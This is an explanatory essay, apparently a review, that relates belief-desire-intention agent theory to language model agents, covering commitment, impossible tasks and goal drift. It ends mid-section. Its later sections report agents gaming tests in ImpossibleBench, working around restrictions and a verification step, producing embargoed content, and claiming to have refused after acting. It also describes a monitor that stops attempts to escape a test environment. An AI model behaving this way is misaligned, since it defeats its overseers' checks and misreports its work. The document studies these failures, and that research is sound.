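# What belief-desire-intention agent research predicts about language model agents

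## How belief-desire-intention agents and language model agents work

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a software agent that stores beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions as separate data and uses them to choose its actions. Beliefs describe the agent's surroundings, desires describe outcomes that would be good to bring about, and intentions record what the agent has committed to doing. Researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, built one of the first such agents in the 1980s, drawing on a theory of human planning by the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman. Over the next decade, engineers applied the design to air traffic management, telecommunications networks and fault diagnosis on the space shuttle.

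Much of the research on BDI agents dealt with agents that give up a plan too early or keep to it long after it has stopped making sense. Language model agents now have the same problem. They run a language model in a loop, where it reads observations, writes reasoning and calls tools. In most cases, unlike in a BDI agent, no stored intention governs what the agent does next. How far the older findings apply to language model agents depends largely on that difference.

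### Bratman's theory of intention

*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) proposed treating intentions as a distinct state of mind. Many philosophers took an intention to be only a combination of desire and belief. On their view, someone who intends to hail a cab by raising an arm just wants a cab and believes that the raised arm will bring one. Bratman pointed to a difference in what people may rationally combine. A man can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, even if he knows that he cannot do both, but he makes a mistake if he intends to do both. Intentions, unlike desires, have to fit together, and fit with the person's beliefs, into one plan that could succeed.

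Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) describes what intentions do once a person has them, using one of his own trips as an example. He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend in the afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine before he has compared its price or comfort with the alternatives. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, the cab and the bus. If he decides to take a cab at six, he will normally try to do so when the time comes, without deliberating again.

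Intentions are also stable, in that people tend not to reconsider them. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected but are still affordable. Rethinking the choice takes time and can disrupt other plans that depend on it, so it may be reasonable to go in even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the concert. The philosopher Donald Davidson had likened an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given present knowledge. Bratman thought this comparison misleading because it hides the reasons for stability. He wrote that people are not "frictionless deliberators", and they need to coordinate with one another and with their later selves. Plans would not help with either kind of coordination if people reconsidered them every time their views changed.

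Some philosophers still hold that intentions reduce to combinations of beliefs and desires. The dispute may not matter much for designing machines. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Cariani argues that if commitments and mere desires do different jobs in a program, the designer has enough reason to treat them separately, whatever they consist of.

### Agents with limited time to think

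*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) brought belief-desire-intention theory from philosophy into engineering. Planning programs at the time typically worked out a complete course of action from a known starting state and assumed that this state would not change until the program had finished. Decision theory took the list of alternatives as given and, in its idealised form, assumed that comparing them took no time or computation. A real agent has to find its alternatives and compare them, and both take time. The longer it deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will change in a way that undermines its reasoning.

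Their solution was to let an agent's existing plans limit what it considers next. In their architecture, adopted plans are stored separately from the plan library, the set of recipes the agent knows. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in the adopted plans, and the opportunity analyser proposes options when the environment changes. A filter then discards any proposal that conflicts with the existing plans, and the agent deliberates by weighing the remaining options against each other.

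The filter must use much less computation than deliberation to be useful, so Bratman and colleagues accepted that it might be crude. It might, for instance, check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. An imperfect filter will let some incompatible options through and block some compatible ones. Adopted plans could also be partial. An agent may decide to buy a book today but leave open which route to take and which card to pay with, because working out details far in advance is often wasted effort.

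A filter with no exceptions would keep the agent on its current plan even when a much better option appeared, so the architecture includes an override, a list of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. Bratman and colleagues illustrated it with an imaginary repair robot called Rosie. Rosie sets out to replace a burnt-out picture tube and discovers on arrival that the contrast on the terminal is turned off. Turning it up conflicts with the intention to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that the decision is worth reopening. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable. Repair would be slightly better than replacement, but the improvement is too small to justify the time needed to work this out. No override can sort all such cases correctly. Making it more sensitive reduces missed opportunities but increases wasted deliberation. Later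 experimenters studied this trade-off by comparing bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step.

All of this assumes that deliberation takes a lot of time or computation. Cariani, following an earlier observation by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, accepts that a separate filter is redundant when an agent can decide from scratch with little of either, but doubts that open-ended planning will generally be like that. The assumption needs checking again for language models because they normally read their whole situation afresh before every action.

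### The BDI control loop

Bratman and colleagues described modules and left the programming to others, but a working system already existed nearby. Georgeff and Lansky had built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) at SRI and presented it in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987). In his paper *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock calls PRS the first implemented BDI architecture, though Georgeff himself later called it one of the first.

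PRS has a database of current beliefs, a set of goals, and a collection of procedures. Each procedure has a condition for its use and a body made up of subgoals, so the system can begin a task before deciding how to do every part. A fixed program, the interpreter, matches procedures to the current goals and beliefs, chooses one, and places it on a stack of procedures in progress. Georgeff and Lansky treated this stack as the system's intentions.

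In one test, PRS controlled a mobile robot named Flakey in a pretend space station. In the full scenario, the robot was supposed to fetch a wrench for an astronaut, stop to deal with a fault when a warning light signaled one in the station's jets, and then return to the wrench. Flakey did much of this. It planned a route, left its room and navigated the corridors. When an experimenter simulated the jet fault from a keyboard, it interrupted whatever it was doing to diagnose the problem, following actual procedures for NASA's shuttle. The demonstration used only one robot and hand-written procedures, but it showed that a program could act on a partly specified plan and drop it for something more urgent.

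A belief-desire-intention agent stores its intentions so that it doesn't have to recompute the best action from its beliefs and goals every time something changes. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, illustrated this with a program that sequences aircraft for landing. The wind may shift while the program is computing the sequence or while the aircraft are flying it. A program that followed decision theory would recompute after every change, but the wind may shift again while it does so. An ordinary program would carry out its first answer to the end, which can leave the aircraft with landing times they can no longer meet. A compromise is to recompute only after significant changes, which requires the program to store the course of action it last chose. Rao and Georgeff called this stored course of action the system's intentions.

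The loop below follows their interpreter, with the filter and the decision to reconsider added as separate lines.

```
repeat
    events     := observe()
    beliefs    := update(beliefs, events)
    options    := generate_options(events, beliefs, goals, intentions)
    candidates := filter(options, intentions)     # discard conflicts
    intentions := intentions + choose(candidates)
    plan       := current plan, or pick_plan(library, intentions, beliefs)
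                  if there is no usable one
    execute(next step of plan)
    intentions := drop_achieved_or_impossible(intentions, beliefs)
    if should_reconsider(events, intentions)
        intentions := deliberate(beliefs, goals, intentions)
```

Programmers write the plan library in advance, and the interpreter only selects plans from it. The line that drops intentions implements a commitment strategy, the rule for when an agent gives up an intention. In this version, the agent drops an intention when it has been achieved or has become impossible, but other rules could be used.

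### A delivery robot through two cycles

For example, a robot might be on the ground floor of an office building, already carrying a parcel. It believes that the lift works and that the time is 11:30. Its library holds two plans for reaching an upper floor. The quick plan requires a working lift, and the slow one uses a ramp at the back of the building.

In the first cycle, the robot receives a request to bring the parcel to room 214 by noon. The interpreter generates the option of delivering it, finds no conflicting intention, and adopts the delivery as an intention. The matching plan has three subgoals: reaching the second floor, driving to the room and handing over the parcel. Since the robot believes that the lift works, the interpreter puts the lift plan on top of the stack for the first subgoal. The robot then executes one step, driving to the lift. Nothing has succeeded or become impossible,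 and the robot has no reason to reconsider its intention.

During the second cycle, the robot's camera picks up an "out of order" sign on the lift, and the mailroom, at the far end of the building, asks for someone to collect a letter before noon. The interpreter overwrites the belief about the lift. Collecting the letter would make the parcel late, so the filter discards the request without comparing the importance of the letter with that of the parcel. (A designer could have the program make that comparison by listing mailroom requests among the override conditions.) The lift plan's precondition no longer holds, so the interpreter takes the plan off the stack. The intention to deliver the parcel remains, with the subgoal of reaching the second floor still open, so the interpreter selects the ramp plan from the library and the robot drives to the ramp.

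### A language model agent on the same errand

A language model agent could control the same robot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools the model calls, and tracks the state of the task. The model takes in text and returns text, and it retains nothing between calls except what the harness passes back in. The text the model receives is the context, and the space for it is the context window.

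```
context := instructions + tool descriptions + request
repeat
    output  := model(context)       # reasoning, perhaps a plan, a tool call
    result  := run_tool(output)
    context := context + output + result + new messages
until output contains no tool call
```

On the first pass, the model reads the request, writes something like "take the lift to the second floor, find room 214, hand over the parcel", and calls a tool that drives the robot to the lift. The harness runs the tool and appends the result, which includes the text of the sign, and the message from the mailroom. On the second pass, the model reads all of this from the start. A capable model will very likely write that the lift is broken, choose the ramp and tell the mailroom to wait, but it could also go for the letter instead. No code checks whether the new request conflicts with the delivery, so whether the robot continues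 the delivery depends on what the model writes on that pass.

Belief, goal and plan all have clear counterparts in this example, but they are not stored separately. The beliefs are sentences in the context. If an earlier message said that the lift works, that sentence remains there beside the later report that the lift is broken, and the model has to give the later report more weight. The goal is in the user's request, which ends up further back as the transcript grows. The plan is part of the reasoning from the first pass, and it can be lost if the harness shortens a long transcript to fit the context window.

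Some harnesses also let the model keep a to-do file, where it lists steps and ticks them off. The file survives when the transcript is shortened, but in the usual setup it affects the next action only when its contents return to the context. An agent may also behave as if it had a plan without having written one anywhere. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plan to Action* that programming agents without a plan in their instructions fall back on workflows learned in training. If these workflows count as plans, they are stored in the network's weights, where neither the user nor the harness can read them.

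| | BDI agent | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Database entries that the interpreter overwrites | Sentences in the context, old beside new |
| Goal | Entry in a goal store | The user's request, or a summary of it |
| Current plan | Stack of plans in progress | Earlier reasoning, a to-do file, or nothing explicit |
| Available plans | Library written by programmers | Whatever the model can generate |
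| Rule for dropping a plan | Line of code | Instruction in the prompt, or habit from training |

Neither kind of agent does better on every point in the table. If both the lift and the ramp are out of use and nobody has written another plan, the classical robot cannot proceed. The language model can generate a new plan, such as asking a passer-by to carry the parcel upstairs.

### Executing a plan and reading a plan

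The row on the current plan hides the difference that matters most. Write *I* for the BDI agent's stack of intentions at a given moment and *a* for its next action. Then

*a* = next(*I*),

where next(*I*) is the next step of the plan on top of the stack. New observations can change the action only by way of the interpreter's rules for changing *I*. For a language model agent, write *c* for the whole context. Its next action is a draw from a probability distribution,

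*a* ~ *p*( · | *c*),

and the plan is one passage of *c* among instructions, error messages, tool results and earlier remarks. A BDI interpreter executes the stored intention. A language model only reads it. Someone who edits the BDI agent's stack changes what the agent will do. Someone who edits the plan in a language model's context changes the odds, and by how much is a matter for experiment. Liu and colleagues describe the plan in a programming agent's prompt as "only advisory" for this reason.

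Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this contrast in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* In one condition, a language model wrote a plan, which went as text into a general loop of reasoning and acting. In another, the model chose a type of plan and ordinary code ran the task through an executor made for that type, so the plan's structure determined the order of events. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks similar to the parcel errand, agents in the general loop carried out all their declared steps in order in only about 22 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the model. One missing or misplaced step fails the whole run, so failures can reflect sensible improvisation as well as forgetting, but the rate is still far below what next(*I*) would give.

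The designer of a harness can choose whether it executes an agent's intentions itself or passes them to the model as text. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) locates the intentions of present-day agents in structured plans, queued tool calls and workflows. If the harness runs a queue of tool calls without calling the model again, it is executing a stored intention in much the way PRS did. A structured plan pasted into the prompt is text for the model to read. Two products that both advertise "planning" may therefore differ in whether they execute stored intentions, which is the property the classical research was about.

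### Predictions and transfer

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) raises the question of whether a language model can really believe or desire anything or only simulates doing so. Cariani's point about reduction applies here too. To compare the two kinds of agent, it is enough that a piece of text or data plays the role of a belief or an intention. An experimenter can test whether it does by changing it and watching what the agent does.

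A finding about belief-desire-intention agents yields a prediction about language model agents if each of its terms has a counterpart that someone can set or measure, and if the result could contradict the prediction. For example, Rao and Georgeff held that commitment saves computation and so improves performance in a changing environment. This predicts that, when thinking uses up a limited budget, a language model agent that keeps its plan from step to step will complete more tasks than one that makes a new plan before every action. The prediction fails if the agent that keeps making new plans does just as well on the same budget.

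A finding about BDI agents transfers to language model agents only if the effect appears under the conditions the classical work specified and the same mechanism produces it. The second requirement is harder to establish. A language model agent may stick to its plan only because text early in the transcript influences the text it generates later. This behavior looks like commitment, but the agent might also persist in cases where a BDI agent's rules would make it stop.

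When an agent departs from a plan in its context, that is not evidence against Bratman's theory. The theory is about intentions that control conduct, and a plan that the model only reads may never have had that control. A fairer test would have the harness store and execute the plan, then check for the benefit that the classical work predicted.

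## When to drop an intention

The BDI control loop removes an intention once the agent has achieved it or can no longer achieve it. Around 1990, two groups of researchers formalized such rules in logic. Their definitions imply what an agent will do if it cannot tell that its goal has become impossible. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 put language model agents in that situation.

### Persistent goals

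Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined intention in terms of beliefs and goals. Their main building block is the persistent goal, which an agent keeps until certain beliefs release it. A compact version of the definition comes from Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*. Let *p* be the condition that the agent wants to bring about and *q* its reason for wanting it. The agent has *p* as a persistent goal when

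```
BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◇p) ∧ [ GOAL(◇p) U ( BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q) ) ]
```

BEL(*p*) means that the agent believes *p*, and GOAL(*p*) means that it has chosen *p* as a goal. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". ◇*p* means that *p* will be true at some time, □*p* means that *p* is true from now on, and *X* U *Y* means that *X* holds until *Y* does, or forever if *Y* never does. In words, the agent believes that *p* is false now, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false.

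The reason *q* is usually a higher goal. A robot that wants to reach the second floor only to deliver a parcel there can drop that goal once somebody else has delivered the parcel. The robot has to know about the delivery, because all the conditions for dropping a goal concern the agent's beliefs. An agent may therefore stop because it wrongly thinks it has succeeded, and it must continue if it has not noticed that its goal is impossible. The definition does not take into account the time and money already spent.

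Cohen and Levesque also assumed that no agent pursues a goal forever, and used this to prove a theorem. Suppose an agent has *p* as a persistent goal, is right whenever it believes *p*, and never concludes that *p* is impossible. It must eventually drop the goal, and it can only do so by coming to believe *p*, so *p* will eventually be true. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005) recounts an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. Suppose someone has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If he never concludes that this is impossible and would not wrongly believe it had happened, the theorem implies that Kohl will eventually be on the summit, even if neither man tries to get him there. Under this definition, a persistent goal limits when an agent may stop wanting something but does not require the agent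 to act on it.

### Three commitment strategies

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treated intention as a state separate from beliefs and goals. This let them vary the rule for dropping intentions without changing the rest of the logic. They represented the future as a tree that branches wherever the agent can choose between actions. A statement about the future is inevitable if it is true on every branch and optional if it is true on at least one.

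A blindly committed agent obeys this axiom:

```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
    inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) ]
```

If the agent intends that φ should come about on every branch, then whatever happens it keeps this intention until it believes φ. Single-minded commitment adds a way out:

```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
    inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) ) ]
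```

Here the agent keeps the intention until it believes φ or no longer believes that any branch leads to φ. Cohen and Levesque's agent needs the firmer belief that *p* will never be true, whereas a single-minded agent may stop as soon as it is unsure whether φ is still possible. With open-minded commitment, the way out depends on the agent's goals:

```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
    inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) ) ]
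```

An open-minded agent keeps its intention to achieve φ until it believes φ or no longer has φ as a goal. Another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms requires agents to believe that their goals are achievable, so φ cannot remain a goal once the agent stops believing that it is possible. An open-minded agent can therefore drop the intention whenever a single-minded agent can, and also when it no longer wants φ. Rao and Georgeff were especially interested in agents that are open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent can change its ends but does not rethink a method that it has settled on.

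Under the axiom about achievable goals, agents can intend only what they believe to be possible, so a blindly committed agent must keep believing that its goal is possible for as long as it has the intention. Rao and Georgeff also assumed that every intention ends at some point. Since a blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, they could prove that it will eventually believe this, though the proof doesn't guarantee that the belief is true.

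### A delivery that becomes impossible

Suppose the delivery robot has to bring its parcel to room 214 by noon. At 11:40 it reaches the fire door, its only way onto the second floor, and finds a notice that the floor is closed for an inspection until one o'clock.

If the robot's program uses blind commitment, the notice makes no difference, and the robot stays at the door trying its plans for getting through. It carries on after noon because it still does not believe that the parcel is in room 214. It also turns down a request to collect a letter from the mailroom, because the errand conflicts with a delivery that can no longer happen on time. An actual program could remain there until its battery ran out. Rao and Georgeff's idealised agent would instead eventually have to believe that it had delivered the parcel, perhaps after leaving it at the fire door and recording it as delivered.

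A single-minded robot updates its beliefs from the notice, finds no possible future in which the parcel arrives by noon, and drops the intention. It can then fetch the letter. To do this, it needs code that can infer "no delivery by noon" from "closed until one". A simple program might instead give up when no plan in its library applies, which is easier to compute but stops too soon if the library lacks a plan that would have worked.

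The open-minded robot also stops at the door, because an impossible delivery cannot remain its goal. If the sender had withdrawn the request at 11:35, the open-minded robot would have turned round on the ramp, while the single-minded one would have driven on to the door.

### Commitment to a time

The example works only because the deadline is part of the goal. The symbol ◇ means "at some time", and the parcel can still reach room 214 after one o'clock, so without "by noon" in φ, a single-minded robot would be right to wait.

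Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, argued that logics in the tradition of Cohen and Levesque had concentrated on commitment to goals and neglected commitment to times. They illustrated this with a household robot named Bobby. The first version of Bobby puts each new order ahead of earlier ones and never finishes anything. The second stops abandoning tasks but leaves each one to the last moment, so when an open bridge delays it on the way to the shop, it arrives minutes after closing. The next version can schedule tasks but not reschedule them. When told at noon to clean the house, it cleans for three hours and misses the shopping trip it had planned for two o'clock.

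In van Zee and colleagues' alternative, the agent stores each intention as a pair (*a*, *t*), an action and a time. Its beliefs and intentions are coherent as long as it considers it possible to carry out all the intended actions. The agent may form an intention before it knows that the conditions for the action will be met, but it must drop the intention once it believes they won't be. Bobby can plan a dinner on the assumption that the guests are coming. If it learns that they aren't, it should drop the cooking and also the shopping, which was only for the dinner. The agent has to check its intentions together as well as one at a time, because Bobby may have enough money for groceries or for cleaning equipment but not for both.

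The check also has a drawback, because whether a goal counts as impossible depends on which actions the agent counts as options. Van Zee and colleagues describe a case where Bobby intends to make both purchases and can rob a bank in between. The two intentions are then coherent, and Bobby's stored beliefs and intentions can imply that it will rob the bank.

### The prediction

Single-minded commitment differs from blind commitment by a single clause, ¬BEL(optional ◇φ), which lets an agent drop an intention when it no longer believes the goal is possible. If the agent never stops believing that, the two axioms require the same behaviour. An agent with no working test for impossibility should therefore act as if it were blindly committed, even if it has been instructed to give up on impossible tasks.

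A language model agent normally has no separate code that runs such a test. The model has to recognise from the text in its context that the task cannot succeed, and then write a reply that contains no further tool call. If models often fail to do this, the prediction is that agents will continue with impossible tasks and, when they do finish, will often report a success that has not occurred. The prediction is wrong if agents reliably stop once their context contains evidence that the task cannot succeed.

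### Starting on an impossible task

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeasiGen, a procedure for turning solvable tasks into impossible ones. The researchers started with 2,327 tasks from four public benchmarks in which the agent has a fixed set of tools, and had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt them. If every successful run on a task used the same tool, they counted that tool as critical and removed it. For example, they might remove the payment tool from a task that involves paying a bill. This produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and judged 94.7 percent to be infeasible.

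Cheng and colleagues then told nine models to decide whether each task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it was not. The false continue rate, which is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model went ahead, ranged from 23.5 to 73.9 percent when averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model | False continue rate (%) | Tokens used when continuing, as a multiple of tokens used when stopping |
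|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9 | 5.0 |

Being good at completing tasks did not make a model good at declining impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original tasks than any other model, but it went ahead with more than half of the impossible ones. The worst results came from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent holds long conversations and changes records as it goes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1 percent of the impossible tasks in that set.

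Some of these failures may not be persistence. In 91 of the 100 cases Cheng and colleagues examined, the agent had written a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. Each model's number of false continues also equals the number of infeasible tasks it answered correctly, so the results do not distinguish agents that kept trying from agents that recited an answer.

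Models continued on infeasible tasks much less often when Cheng and colleagues divided the work between a planner, which breaks the task down, and an executor, which calls the tools. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8 percent of infeasible tasks alone, but only on 2.6 percent as the planner for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 54.6 percent alone to 7.3 percent as the planner for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the best model alone but improved much less as the planner, to between 12.6 and 17.5 percent. Swapping the executor changed little. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to work out which capabilities the task needs before the executor calls any tools, so it can detect a missing one early.

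If so, the Qwen and DeepSeek models could already recognise a missing tool, but the instruction to judge feasibility was not enough to make them check for one. The prediction would then need amending, because the models could test for impossibility but did not reliably do so. However, the false continue rate counts only infeasible tasks, so a planner that stopped too readily on every task would also do well on it.

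In FeasiGen, the model judges whether a task is feasible before starting it. This tests whether an agent adopts an impossible goal. Rao and Georgeff ruled out such goals by requiring agents to believe that their goals are achievable. Commitment strategies matter only when something changes after the agent has started pursuing a goal.

### Stopping partway

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested this later stage. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change to the instructions, the tools or the environment. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right.

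In 97 of the pairs, the agent can discover the reason to stop only by using its tools. The tasks in which a critical tool fails are the most similar to the robot at the fire door. In pairs where the model had completed the normal version, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped every time the tool failed, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 96.2 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped only 31 percent of the time. The prediction of blind commitment is therefore wrong for the stronger models when the obstacle is as plain as a broken tool.

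It does better when the agent has to draw a conclusion from what it finds. In one task, a file's metadata gives 2024 as the approved version of a document, while an official registry gives 2025. On tasks with such conflicting evidence, no model stopped in more than 52.5 percent of the pairs whose normal version it could complete. The agent can still produce the document in these tasks, but it no longer has reason to think the document would be the right one, so they test something closer to Cohen and Levesque's *q* than to strict impossibility.

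In 74 percent of the runtime cases where an agent should have stopped and did not, a tool result had already shown it the evidence, so failure to notice the problem explains only a minority of the errors. Sometimes the agent remarked on the evidence, as when GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Under Rao and Georgeff's axioms, an agent cannot keep intending something it believes to be impossible. A language model agent has no such rule, so it can write down a problem and carry on.

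Seven models that were asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions cancelled before they noticed the contradiction, leaving the simulated traveller without a seat. A single-minded robot that checked for impossibility only after each step could make the same mistake. Van Zee and colleagues' coherence check requires the cancellation and the rebooking to be possible together before the agent commits to either, so it would have prevented the mistake if the agent had believed from the start that the rebooking could not be done.

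Across all tasks where agents should have stopped, they delivered a result without refusing in 19.7 percent of runs. In another 2.6 percent, they carried out the action or delivered the result, then claimed to have refused. The confident wrong results resemble what happens to the blind agent in Rao and Georgeff's proof, which comes to believe it has succeeded when it may not have. But a report of success is weak evidence of what a model represents internally, since the model may write one because completed tasks usually end that way.

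### Sunk costs

An agent that continues despite seeing a reason to stop might be protecting the work it has already done. People often do this, and psychologists call it escalation of commitment. In the standard experiment, a participant invests in one division of a company, learns how the investment turned out, and then splits a second sum between two divisions. People tend to put more into a failing division if they chose it themselves.

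Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran versions of this experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini in 6,500 trials. When the model decided alone, it did the opposite, giving the original division less money after a bad outcome if it had made the first investment itself (an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million) than if a predecessor had ($5.18 million). In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported an executive who wanted to put more money into a division that had continued to decline.

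The result changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. The pairs escalated in 99.2 percent of trials when the copies were equals, and in 46.2 percent when one was in charge and the other only advised. In another experiment, Barkett and colleagues told the model to play a finance executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's tuition. The model gave that division 68.95 percent of the money on average.

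This last result is hard to interpret, because a model playing an executive with so much at stake may only be doing what such an executive would do. The experiments also involved no tools, and the goal never became impossible, since a failing division can recover. Still, they give little reason to think that a language model agent working alone continues because of what it has spent. In that respect, o4-mini's behavior fits Cohen and Levesque's definition, in which past costs play no role. The experiment with two equals is more worrying for systems in which several agents decide together.

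### Working around the obstacle

An agent may also continue because it has found a way to proceed that its user would not accept. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that a program could pass the tests only by exploiting them. Frontier models often did so, and stronger models generally cheated more.

Either a blindly committed agent or a single-minded one could behave this way. If a single-minded agent's goal is that the tests pass, and it counts tampering with them as an option, then some branch still leads to success and the agent has no reason to give up, as in the example of Bobby's bank robbery. The agent may be testing for impossibility correctly but over too many options. In that case, telling it to give up on impossible tasks would not help. The designer would have to exclude forbidden actions from the options, so that the goal counts as impossible when only forbidden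 routes remain.

The same ambiguity arises outside coding benchmarks. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Liu, Zhang and colleagues saw a small instance in their tests, when Claude Opus 4.7 used a different tool to get past a required verification step. FeasiGen gives better evidence about blind commitment because its closed tool sets leave agents few workarounds. Models continued there too, which suggests that workarounds are not the whole explanation.

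Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a remedy that does not depend on the model's judgement. A classifier monitors for attempts to probe aggressively or break out of a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags any of these, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Code outside the model therefore stops the agent, much as a BDI interpreter removes an intention. However, the classifier covers only a narrow set of triggers and would not stop an agent that was wasting effort on an ordinary but impossible task.

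### Whether training explains it

Developers train agents largely on solvable tasks and reward them for reaching the solution. A model trained this way gets plenty of practice at overcoming obstacles but little at recognising when one can't be overcome. It might learn to treat every failure as a reason to try something else.

Cheng and colleagues found some support for this when they compared model families. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the largest continued on infeasible tasks much less often than the smallest. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model continued more often than the 70-billion-parameter model. It tended to offer partial answers and alternative suggestions where the smaller model refused, which they consider consistent with training that rewards engagement over refusal. They conclude that each family's training choices matter more than model size.

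Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that learning to finish tasks does not also teach a model to stop. A model that completed the normal version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the altered version, with an average correlation of −0.10. Open-weight and closed models completed tasks almost equally well, but closed models stopped correctly in 62.4 percent of cases, compared with 53.1 percent for open-weight models.

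None of these experiments varied the training reward, so they cannot show that it causes the persistence. The planner experiment also suggests that training is not the only cause, because Qwen3.5-122B stopped far more often as a planner even though it had the same weights in both roles.

Newer models are better at stopping in some model families but not in others. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' tests, the share of cases in which a model stopped correctly rose by 13 percentage points across the Claude models and by 22 across the Gemini models. The Gemini comparison is between Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two differ in more than release date. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek lines, later models completed more tasks but stopped correctly less often. All the models in the benchmark date from May 2026 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

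The trend differs among the four lines, which suggests that developers can also teach a model to stop, and that some have put more effort into it than others. If rewarding finished tasks made agents persistent whatever else their training included, we would expect the same trend in all four. To find out how much the reward matters, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without credit for stopping at the right point, and run both versions on tasks that become impossible halfway through.

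## Keeping a goal over a long run

Over a long run, a language model agent may also gradually stop acting on its assigned goal, or start acting on a different one, without deciding to or following a rule for dropping goals. Researchers call this goal drift. The classical theories of commitment have no name for it, because a BDI agent loses an intention only when its program removes it.

### Storing a goal and rereading it

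A BDI agent doesn't have to do anything to keep a stored intention. The intention stays the same, even after ten thousand cycles, unless the program removes it. The delivery robot can spend an hour on detours without its intention to reach room 214 weakening.

Every time a language model agent acts, it has to work out its goal from its context. If, for illustration, it had a 1 percent chance at each step of acting on some other goal, its chance of completing *n* steps without a lapse would be 0.99ⁿ, or about 37 percent for 100 steps. Isolated lapses might do little harm, but each one stays in the context, where it can make another more likely. Drift does not have to keep growing, however. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift in conversations over many turns settled at a finite level, which reminders of the goal could lower.

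A harness usually shortens a long context by replacing it with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long runs, often triggered well before the context window is full. An agent can usually recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that a rule found only in the context is lost if the summary omits it. A summary can also add material that was not in the context. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The agent cannot tell a plan the summarising model made up from a fact about its environment, so it may pursue an intention it never adopted.

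Belief-desire-intention research predicts that a language model agent's goal can weaken or be replaced by another even though the agent has never judged the original goal achieved, impossible or unwanted. This should happen more often when the context records a lot of behaviour aimed at other goals. The prediction is wrong if agents keep to their goals whatever the context contains.

### A simulated fund manager

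*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as portfolio managers at a fictional firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave the agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent received a budget and used tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks suited the assigned goal, and others suited a competing goal such as maximising profit.

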